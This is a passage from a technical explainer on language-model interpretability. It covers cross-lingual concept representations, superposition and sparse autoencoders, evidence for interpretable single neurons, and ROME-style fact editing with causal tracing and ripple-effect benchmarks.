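In the middle range, the patch changed the language but not the concept, so the model must determine the output language before the concept reaches the last token. To change the concept alone, the researchers overwrote the hidden states of the word to be translated, from one layer onward. The model then output the Chinese word for "book".

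Both results are also compatible with a model that has a separate *book* for each language and a separate route for translating between each pair. To rule this out, Dumas and colleagues averaged the hidden states for the same concept across prompts in five input languages. Suppose that each hidden state is a sum $z_C + z_\ell$ of a part for the concept and a part for the language. Averaging over $k$ languages then gives

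$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(z_C + z_{\ell_i}) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

and the concept part survives intact. If concept and language were inseparable, the average would be a mixture of different concepts, and translation should suffer. Instead, the average made the correct Chinese word more likely than a single prompt did. The researchers found the same improvement in five other models.

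Different attention heads can carry a word's concept and the output language. Feucht and colleagues patched the outputs of concept heads from a Spanish–Italian translation prompt for "child" into a Japanese–Chinese prompt, and Llama-2-7b produced "child" in Chinese. Patching the heads that supply function vectors, which represent the task, changed the output language but not the concept. These interventions show that the model uses this information, but they cover only single words with ready translations. Concepts that languages divide up differently might not separate from the output language as cleanly.

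### How context moves a concept

A vector that works in several languages might still change with what a sentence is about. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) studied this in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, using 23 models from six families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They put about 1,000 English words into a neutral sentence, "Thinking of the following concept: …", and into five others that asked about the concept's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes or general knowledge about it.

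The displacement of a word $w$ under a framing $\tau$ is the difference between its hidden state in that framing and its hidden state in the neutral sentence $\tau_0$:

$$d_\tau(w) = h(w, \tau) - h(w, \tau_0)$$

If the hidden state for "Paris" were (2, 4) in the neutral sentence and (3, 4.5) in the sentence about feelings, its displacement would be (1, 0.5). If the framing added the same vector to every concept, the displacement of "Rome" would also be (1, 0.5).

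Real displacements varied much more than this. In the four models for which Hu, Niu and Varma plot the results, the leading direction, along which displacements differ most from word to word, explained only 7% to 15% of their variance. This figure describes variation around the average displacement, so it doesn't measure how large the average is. The angles give a better idea of that. A typical displacement was about 38 to 50 degrees away from the average direction, whereas random directions would be about 90 degrees away. A framing therefore moves concepts in a partly common direction, and adding one vector is a useful approximation, as the researchers accept, but it leaves out a large part of what happens to each word.

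The remaining differences are partly related to meaning. Words with many close neighbours in word2vec moved less, and concrete words stayed closer to the average direction than abstract ones. The correlations were modest, and the strongest was about −0.4.

The pattern was also similar across models. Two models can't share coordinates, since their vectors may even have different lengths, but researchers can compare which words move alike in each. Hu, Niu and Varma set aside a fifth of the words and predicted their displacements in one model from similarities in another. For a held-out word $w$, they measured the similarity $s_j$ between its displacement and that of every other word $w_j$ in Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba. They then used these similarities as weights to average displacements $d'$ in a second model:

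$$\hat{d}'(w) = \frac{\sum_j s_j\, d'(w_j)}{\sum_j |s_j|}$$

In all three target models, the predictions matched the real displacements better than predictions from shuffled weights, which were close to useless. The directions still matched after the researchers subtracted the average displacement, so the match can't come only from the shift that all words share.

These findings refute the ideas that a concept has the same vector in every context and that a context adds the same vector to every concept. They don't rule out stable relations between concepts. When Hu, Niu and Varma compared models on the same framing, most pairs of models had similar patterns of which concepts lay near each other, much more similar than when the framings were mixed up. A direction such as *male* to *female* could also stay about the same across contexts, because a context can move two words and barely change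 the difference between them, but Hu, Niu and Varma didn't test this. In the analogy tests on Llama-2-7b, every word in a task followed the same phrase. Without the phrases, accuracy on currencies fell sharply, possibly because a word like "real" is not recognisable as money by itself.

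## Single neurons or combinations of neurons in language models

A hidden state is a sum, and many of its terms come from single neurons. If each neuron in a feed-forward layer has an activation $a_i$ and a vector $w_i$ of outgoing weights, the layer adds

$$\Delta^{\text{FFN}} = \sum_i a_i\, w_i$$

to the hidden state. If one neuron were active exactly when a text is about Paris, and its vector made words connected with Paris more likely, researchers could give the location of the concept as a layer and a number.

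Neurons in language models rarely seemed to work like this. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) describes a neuron in a small model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things polysemantic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two other discouraging results from 2023. In a one-layer model at Anthropic, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could explain about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

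### How two neurons can hold three concepts

The leading explanation was superposition, in which concepts outnumber neurons because their directions overlap. Suppose that a layer has two neurons for three unrelated concepts, *Paris*, *violin* and *enzyme*. It can place their directions 120 degrees apart:

$$d_P = (0.71,\ 0.71) \qquad d_V = (-0.97,\ 0.26) \qquad d_E = (0.26,\ -0.97)$$

Both neurons are now polysemantic. The first has a positive activation for Paris and for enzymes, the second for Paris and for violins. (Neurons in many current models can also have negative activations.) Later parts of the network can still recover a concept by taking the dot product of the activations $x$ with its direction. The result is the concept's own strength $s_i$ plus interference from every other active concept:

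$$d_i \cdot x = s_i + \sum_{j \neq i} s_j\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

For any two of these concepts, $d_i \cdot d_j$ is −0.5. If the network treats negative results as zero, it gets these readings:

| Active concepts | Activations of the two neurons | *Paris* | *violin* | *enzyme* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris | 0.71, 0.71 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| violin | −0.97, 0.26 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| enzyme | 0.26, −0.97 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
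| Paris and violin | −0.26, 0.97 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| all three | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A concept active alone is read at full strength, two active together are each read at half strength, and three cancel out, so the arrangement works well for concepts that rarely occur together. It also works much better with more neurons, because a space with many dimensions has room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions have a typical dot product of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, and a hundred other active concepts would disturb a reading by only about 0.16. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a very small network to store 400 features with 30 neurons.

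Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, though. A layer with two neurons could hold just two concepts, in the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Each neuron would respond to both concepts, but the concepts wouldn't interfere because their directions are at right angles. A neuron might also seem polysemantic because it tracks a single quantity that the observer doesn't recognise. Entropy rises when a gas gets warmer and also when two gases mix, so someone who had never studied thermodynamics might think that an entropy neuron responded to two unrelated things.

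### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts overlap, researchers have to separate them before they can study them. Their usual tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activity of the first. They run the language model on a large amount of text and record a vector $x$ at one place, such as the hidden state after a certain layer. An encoder turns $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $f$, called features:

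$$f = g\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

The two $b$ terms are learned offsets, and $g$ is a function that sets most of the features to zero. In one common version it keeps only a fixed number of the largest, such as 32. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from the few features that are left:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to bring $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ becomes the direction of one feature. Because the autoencoder can use only a few features for each input, it reconstructs inputs best when each feature matches something that is either present or absent as a whole. In the two-neuron example, a good encoder would turn the activations (0.71, 0.71) into 1 for *Paris* and 0 for the other concepts. To find out what a feature responds to,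 researchers collect the passages in which it is strongest and often ask another language model what those passages have in common.

The best-known feature, which responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, is one of millions that Anthropic extracted from Claude Sonnet in 2024. Such features were active across languages and for images as well as text, according to a summary in *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*, and the features nearest to this one concerned San Francisco and California. When Anthropic turned the feature up far beyond its normal strength, the model brought the bridge into unrelated answers and even claimed to be the bridge. The intervention shows that the feature's direction affects what the model writes. It doesn't show whether the model has a single unit for the bridge, because the feature belongs to the autoencoder and its direction may combine many neurons.

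Autoencoders also lose much of what the model uses. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) estimated how much a model's predictions worsen when an autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the hidden state at one layer. The predictions usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its random starting weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in those weights. With 131,000 features for a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared again when the starting weights changed. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way of dividing up a model's activity, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

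### Readable features in untrained networks

Autoencoders can even find readable features in a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of the Pythia language models (70 million to 7 billion parameters) with random numbers of the same average size and spread. They trained autoencoders on both the original and the random models. A larger language model then described each feature and tried to identify, from the description alone, which tokens had activated it.

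In the larger models, descriptions of features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones, though the gap was wider in the smallest models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where each token got a new random embedding vector every time it occurred.

That control suggests why the random networks did so well. A random network with fixed embeddings still produces similar activations each time it processes "Paris", and any given word is absent from most text. An autoencoder can therefore learn a feature that is active only on the token "Paris", which "the word Paris" correctly describes. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks mostly responded to one token or a few. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as features for more abstract concepts should, but the usual scores don't measure this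 difference.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that the problem affects most methods in the field. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis of the time found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. Méloux and colleagues ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a language model with random weights, and a simple probe could still predict better than chance whether a review was favourable. Interventions have the same problem, since an earlier study led by Méloux found several incompatible explanations of the same behaviour in small networks, even random ones.

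Méloux and colleagues want researchers, at a minimum, to repeat each analysis on the same architecture with random weights and test whether the trained network does better. When they did this for probes, some findings disappeared and the rest became much weaker.

### The return to neurons

Studies in 2026 renewed the case for analysing language models by their neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons of neurons with autoencoder features measured the wrong values. Those comparisons usually used the output of a feed-forward layer, after its second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations of the neurons themselves. The layer's non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives some reason to expect training to align concepts with individual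 neurons, but not with individual numbers in the output.

They tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which should continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". For each neuron, they estimated how much it contributes to the change in the model's preference when the subject changes. They kept the neurons with the largest estimates and fixed all the others at their average activations. Let $m(C)$ be the strength of the preference for the right verb when only the chosen neurons vary, $m(M)$ its strength in the intact model and $m(\varnothing)$ its strength when every neuron is at its average. The share of the behaviour that survives is

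$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

They also tried the reverse, fixing only the chosen neurons, which should destroy the preference. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons came close to a perfect result on both tests. The same task needed a similar number of autoencoder features, but circuits built from the layers' outputs had to be about 100 times larger than circuits built from neurons. In a second task, the model had to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small sets of neurons carried the separate steps, such as city to state, and changing their activations changed the answer.

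Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in October 2026. From preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job and 7% have two related jobs, while 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative would count as two poles with one main job each.

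Cammarata thinks most of the apparent mixtures come from a process he calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", a phrase that doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might find its inputs unrelated, but each step is a small extension of the one before. Under superposition, by contrast, concepts could share a neuron just because they rarely interfere.

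Cammarata also rejects some of the original evidence for superposition, which he had helped to find. In 2019 he and Chris Olah saw a car feature in the image model InceptionV1 spread into a set of neurons for dogs, and they took this to mean that the network stored *car* as a combination of neurons. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads the combination. When he retrained the model with newer design features but the same size and data, almost every neuron in its last layer became easy to interpret. Smaller versions had neurons for broader categories, such as all cars, rather than arbitrary mixtures. By contrast, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) found that in AlexNet, an older image model, combinations of neurons gave more complete and clearer explanations than single neurons did. Both results could be right, because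 Cammarata attributes hard-to-interpret neurons partly to older architectures.

The figure of 90% depends on judgement, as Cammarata accepts. One neuron activates strongly for the *Titanic* and weakly for other voyages and steam engines. Whether it represents one concept depends on how weak an activation the researcher counts and how broad a concept can be.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported more exact measurements, made at Goodfire on one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each layer of this mixture-of-experts model has many separate groups of neurons, and a component called a router chooses a few groups for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations within the chosen groups to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. The researchers then grouped each neuron's activations according to which other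 neurons caused them and which used the result. Most neurons had a single group or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare role involving tornadoes.

AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, which Tigges and colleagues then tested. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That result alone isn't strong evidence of a learned concept, because a description such as "the word Paris" could do equally well for a feature in a random network. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. A random network could not pass this test because it has no ability to predict text. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are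 genuinely polysemantic.

### What a neuron writes

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, start their descriptions of neurons from the vector $w_i$ that a neuron adds to the hidden state, whereas most descriptions start from the texts that activate the neuron. They read this vector with the J-lens, an approximate linear map that shows which words a vector tends to make the model produce. Researchers build the map by calculating how small changes at one layer affect later activity and averaging over many tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some tokens contribute very noisy values to the average, and built an improved map that mostly leaves those tokens out.

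The change of approach helps explain one neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The neuron is active in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to output "John", a word that doesn't appear in an automated description of what activates the neuron.

In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers, and the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. This is evidence against researchers' earlier suspicion that each layer uses its own coordinates, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare. In Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons detected harmful text better than keyword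 searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and their vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did.

Shone and Dunlap found that facts were spread over many neurons. They usually had to change a large number of neurons before the model got a fact wrong, but these neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. For "The capital of France is", one could imagine some neurons adding *France*, others *capital cities* and others *Paris*, with enough overlap that the model would still answer correctly without any one of them. No single neuron would store the fact, even though each would be readable. Editing a fact would then mean changing weights that affect many neurons together.

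### How many neurons a token needs

The Goodfire measurements of how few activations matter came from one model, and larger models may not be simpler. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the pruning test on 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9%, rather than the number of neurons, and counted how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In the four families of models without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed about 20 times as many.

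| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers are consistent with the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues needed for subject-verb agreement. Their circuit only has to choose between two forms of a verb, with every other neuron held at its average, while the pruned models have to predict whole texts with all pruned neurons set to zero. Still, to explain everything that affects one token in the largest Gemma 3, a researcher would have to start from more than 250,000 neurons, even if each had a clear description.

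The study also qualifies the Goodfire figure. Tigges and colleagues pruned only the groups that the router chooses and left alone a shared group that is always on. With that group included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 8%, although a different way of ranking neurons lowered the share to 12%. The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because it sends each group only some of the tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a simple clustering method sorted the tokens instead. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run this check on the model from the Goodfire study, where the choice of group depends much less on the token.

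Increasing a model's size may make only some of its neurons more selective. In *Do neurons specialize more as models grow larger?*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that behave alike in separately trained models. Larger models have more of these neurons, and the neurons are more selective, but they make up a smaller share of the total. The remaining neurons do not become selective in the same way.

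These results also depend on which texts the researchers used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that an explanation should predict what a model does in unfamiliar situations, and asks for tests on gibberish, on patterns that the model must learn within the prompt, and on prompts designed to get around its safety training. A neuron could have a different function in such texts than in ordinary web pages.

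### A readable neuron and a concept in one neuron

A neuron is readable if a short description covers what it responds to or what it adds. A concept is in one neuron if the neuron is active whenever the model uses the concept and removing the neuron removes only that concept. The 2026 studies give good evidence that many neurons are readable, at least when strongly active, but little evidence that concepts are in single neurons. The work on facts suggests that they are not.

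The "John" neuron is readable, but it doesn't store either John by itself. The software and the Gospel writer share a name, so other neurons have to distinguish them. Similarly, in the four-unit code for Paris and Rome, unit 1 was readable as *city*, but *Paris* was the combination of units 1 and 3. Cammarata's smaller image models probably work in a similar way, because if a single neuron covers all cars, a network needs other neurons to identify a particular kind of car. Brain researchers use the term "grandmother cell" for the stronger idea of a nerve cell that stands for one person and nothing else.

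Readable neurons are also compatible with superposition elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the hidden state but not among the neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that compression is needed much more in the hidden state. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, each of the 32 feed-forward layers has 14,336 neurons, which all add their vectors to a hidden state of only 4,096 numbers. If Linsefors is right, researchers could study the feed-forward layers neuron by neuron, but would still need directions, or something like an autoencoder, to find a concept in the hidden state.

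## Editing a fact: knowledge in the weights of a language model

A language model keeps only its weights between uses, so a model that can name the capital of France must somehow store that fact in them. One way to find out how is to change some of the weights and see whether the answer changes. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) did this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, using a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). In one demonstration, they changed a single weight matrix in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and the model then placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

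The new location also appeared in text that didn't repeat the edited sentence. When Meng and colleagues prompted the model about travelling to the tower from Berlin and about nearby sights, it continued as if the tower were in Rome. *But is it really in Rome?* quotes an edited model that put the tower "right across from St Peter's Basilica".

### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

The method depends on a way of looking at the feed-forward layer. The activation that multiplies each neuron's outgoing vector $w_i$ depends on how well the incoming hidden state $x$ matches the neuron's incoming weights $k_i$:

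$$\Delta^{\text{FFN}} = \sum_i f(k_i \cdot x)\, w_i$$

where $f$ is the layer's non-linear function. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) calls $k_i$ a key and $w_i$ a value. (They have nothing to do with the keys and values of attention heads.) Its conjecture is that each key matches some pattern in the text, and that the value favours the tokens that usually come next after that pattern. The layer would then work like a list of entries, except that many entries can match a little and the output blends their values. These values are nearly as easy to interpret as the features of sparse autoencoders, the finding that gives *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) its title.

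Meng and colleagues took a less local view. They treated the activations of all the layer's neurons together as one key $k$, and the layer's second matrix $W$ as a memory that turns it into a value, $v = Wk$. One matrix can hold many such pairs as a sum:

$$W = v_1 k_1^\top + v_2 k_2^\top + \dots$$

If the keys have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, multiplying $W$ by $k_1$ gives $v_1$, because every term except the first becomes zero. Each term is a rank-one matrix, which scales its value vector by the input's component along its key. No single neuron has to represent a fact, but if keys overlap, the output for one key also includes some of the values stored under the others.

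### Causal tracing

To decide which layer to edit, Meng and colleagues first looked for the activations that matter when the model recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the correct next word is "Seattle".

1. In the first run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers record every hidden state.
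2. In the second, they add random noise to the embedding vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the third, they keep the noise but patch in one hidden state from the first run, at one token and one layer.

The effect of that hidden state is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second. The probability in the second run is usually low enough that it can rise a lot. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a similar prompt, in which noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 92% to 0.1%.

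Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Restoring one hidden state, in layer 15 at the last token of the subject, could recover 8.7 of those points. For the Space Needle, that token is only "le", because the tokeniser splits "Needle" in two. Hidden states at the end of the prompt also had strong effects in the last layers, as expected, since the model makes its prediction there.

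At the last token of the subject, restoring the output of feed-forward layers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention layers. Researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers at once here, so the method can't identify a single layer. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model add what the model has learned about the subject, and that attention heads in later layers copy this to the end of the prompt. With "The capital of France is", the middle layers would add information about Paris at the token "France", and attention would copy it to "is".

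### The rank-one edit

An edit needs a key, a value and a change to $W$. To get the key for the Eiffel Tower, the researchers run the model on about 50 short texts that end with the tower's name, and average the neuron activations at the last token. For the value, they search for a vector that would make the model predict "Rome" if the layer produced it at that token. The search also penalises changes in how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a", so that it still treats the tower as a tower. Only then do they change the matrix. In simplified form, the new matrix is

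$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}$$

The difference $v - Wk$ is what must be added to the layer's current output, $Wk$, to get $v$. The product $W'k$ equals $Wk$ plus this difference, so $W'k = v$.

Suppose that $W$ is the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and that the key $(1, 0)$ should now produce the value $(0, 1)$. Then

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

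| Key | Output before the edit | Output after the edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

The key $(0, 1)$ is at right angles to the edited key, so its output doesn't change. The key $(0.6, 0.8)$ overlaps with the edited key, so its output moves by 0.6 times the full change. If the key for the Louvre overlaps with the key for the Eiffel Tower, the edit also moves the output for the Louvre part of the way towards Rome.

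The formula that Meng and colleagues actually use limits this damage. It replaces $k^\top$ with $(C^{-1}k)^\top$, where the matrix $C$ records which directions keys usually have, estimated from Wikipedia text:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

If almost every key in ordinary text were $(0.6, 0.8)$, this version would leave that key's output nearly unchanged. The spillover would instead fall on the rare key $(0, 1)$, whose output would become about $(0.75, 0.25)$. A real layer has thousands of neurons, which leaves far more room to keep an edit from affecting common keys.

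Meng and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 false statements. They measured how often the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, both for the statement itself and for paraphrases. They also measured how often the right answer remained more probable for similar subjects. For example, after an edit that moves Paris out of France, the model should still place Marseille in France.

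| | New answer, same wording | New answer, paraphrases | Right answer, similar subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before editing | 22% | 25% | 78% |
| Further training of one layer | 100% | 88% | 40% |
| ROME | 100% | 96% | 75% |

Edits can have odd effects on longer text. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model described him as a physician and did not describe the physicist Robert Millikan as one. But it also said Curie invented the first vaccine, which was not part of the edit.

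ROME also works in only one direction. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" doesn't change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", because the second sentence has a different subject and so a different key. A later method by the same group, MEMIT, can change thousands of facts and spreads each change over several layers.

### Why a successful edit doesn't show where a fact was

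In GPT-2 XL, edits carried over to paraphrases best when they were made in the middle layers, close to where causal tracing had found the strongest effects. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that these layers store the facts. But both results were averages over many facts. If GPT-J stores one fact in layer 5 and another in layer 17, an edit to either fact should work better in the layer that stores that fact.

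Hase and colleagues tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with how much editing that layer raised the probability of the new answer. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but editing layers 4 to 9 could still change them.

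The 94.7% figure is less impressive than it looks. ROME averaged above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from the last layer's poor results. But they found the same lack of connection with other editing methods, other measures of success and a second model. They also tried tasks in which knowing a fact's location should help more, such as erasing or strengthening the fact. Tracing never explained more than about another 3% of the variation.

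Editing a layer can change a model's answer even if that layer didn't supply the original one, because each layer adds its output to the hidden state. Suppose layer 17 adds 2 units in a direction that favours "Paris", and an edit makes layer 6 add 5 units in a direction that favours "Rome". The model will answer "Rome" even if layer 17 still adds its 2 units for "Paris". Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". A successful edit shows that a layer can supply an answer, and causal tracing shows which activations carried the answer in one run, but neither identifies the weights that supplied the original answer.

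### Facts that should change with the edit

If a knowledge base lists the Eiffel Tower in Paris and Paris in France, changing the tower's city to Rome also changes its country to Italy the next time the rule interpreter runs. The RippleEdits benchmark tests whether edits to a language model have similar consequences. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) uses the musician Prince as an example. After an edit that gives Prince a different sibling, the model should give the new sibling's profession when asked what Prince's sibling does for a living. It should also name the new sibling when a question refers to Prince by his full name or as the founder of Paisley Park Records. Other questions cover what follows from the relation itself, such as that Prince is the new sibling's brother. *ChainEdit* (2025) calls these logical consequences the most challenging kind.

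*SUIT* (2025) compares three editing methods, including its own, on 100 edits about well-known people and things:

| Question after the edit | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses another name for the subject | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| Asks for a further fact about the new answer | 26% | 48% | 50% |
| Asks for a logical consequence | 19% | 21% | 26% |
| Describes the subject through another fact | 0% | 0% | 0% |

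The two newer methods do well when only the name changes, but they still miss about three-quarters of the logical consequences. (The row of zeros may rest on very few questions.)

Some failures could simply mean that the edit didn't work. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) separates failed edits from successful edits whose logical consequences the model misses, using models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. A correction to MEMIT made many more edits succeed. But on the facts that MEMIT changed both with and without the correction, the score for logical consequences was the same either way, at 33% in one model and 50% in the other. The key-value view may explain why a better edit doesn't help. A question about the new sibling's brother has the sibling as its subject, and an edit to Prince's key hardly affects the sibling's key.

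Editing linked facts together works better. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) tested this on LLaMA3-8B, with questions that depend on chains of two to four facts. Its method scored 9.4% higher than the best rival overall and 15.8% higher on chains of four. However, the method receives every changed fact in the chain as part of the edit, so the model doesn't have to infer one change from another. *PropMEND* (2025) instead trains a second network to produce weight changes that spread to implied facts. It also warns that a model can answer some of the benchmark's questions, such as the one about the founder of Paisley Park Records, by copying the edited answer.

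### Separate associations or a geometry

ROME assumes that a layer holds separate pairs of keys and values. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, call this kind of storage associative memory. If $\Phi(u)$ is the vector for an item $u$, the model's score for the answer $v$ is

$$s(u, v) = \Phi(u)^\top W\, \Phi(v), \qquad W = \sum_{(a,b)} \Phi(a)\,\Phi(b)^\top$$

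where the sum runs over the pairs the model has learned. The vectors can be random, like Wikidata's codes, because $W$ holds all the links. In a geometric memory, the facts are in the arrangement of the vectors themselves. In the simplest case the score is just

$$s(u, v) = \Phi(u) \cdot \Phi(v)$$

and two items can have similar vectors because they are linked through other items, even if they never occurred together in training.

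The researchers compared the two with path-star graphs, in which many arms of equal length run out from a centre. A small one might have arms a1–a2–a3 and b1–b2–b3, with a1 and b1 next to the centre. They trained a transformer on every link, such as a2–a3, in both directions. For three-quarters of the arms, they also trained it to name the first node on the way from the centre to a given end, so that a3 gives a1. They then tested it on the remaining arms, for which it had seen only the individual links.

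An associative memory would have to go from a3 to a2 to a1, and in the real graphs this could take up to ten steps, with no intermediate answers to learn from. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that this should be extremely hard to learn, because the number of possible chains grows exponentially with their length. Yet the model reached up to 100% accuracy on unseen arms, in graphs with as many as 50,000 nodes. Its embedding vectors for the two ends of the same arm were closer together than those for the ends of different arms. If the a-nodes are all near $(1, 0)$ and the b-nodes near $(0, 1)$, then a3 · a1 is about 1 and a3 · b1 is about 0, so a single comparison gives the answer.

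The geometry appeared even when the model learned only single links and never had to find a path. The researchers showed that small networks with fixed random vectors could learn the same links associatively. On a small graph, an associative memory formed in two training steps, while a geometric one took about 100. The geometry also doesn't describe such graphs much more compactly. It is still unclear why training produces it anyway.

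If a language model stores facts geometrically, an edit may be hard to contain, because moving one item's vector changes its relation to every other item. In an associative memory, an edit to one pair has too little effect, because it leaves in place whatever the model learned separately about that pair's consequences. The RippleEdits results look more like associative memory. But MEMIT and its successors write new key-value pairs, so the results may reflect the editing methods more than how the model stored the facts. The evidence for geometric memory also comes from artificial graphs and fairly small models. Noroozizadeh and colleagues accept that the associative view is enough for unconnected facts, and a model can't work out the capital of Japan from the capital of France.

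### Taking the weights apart

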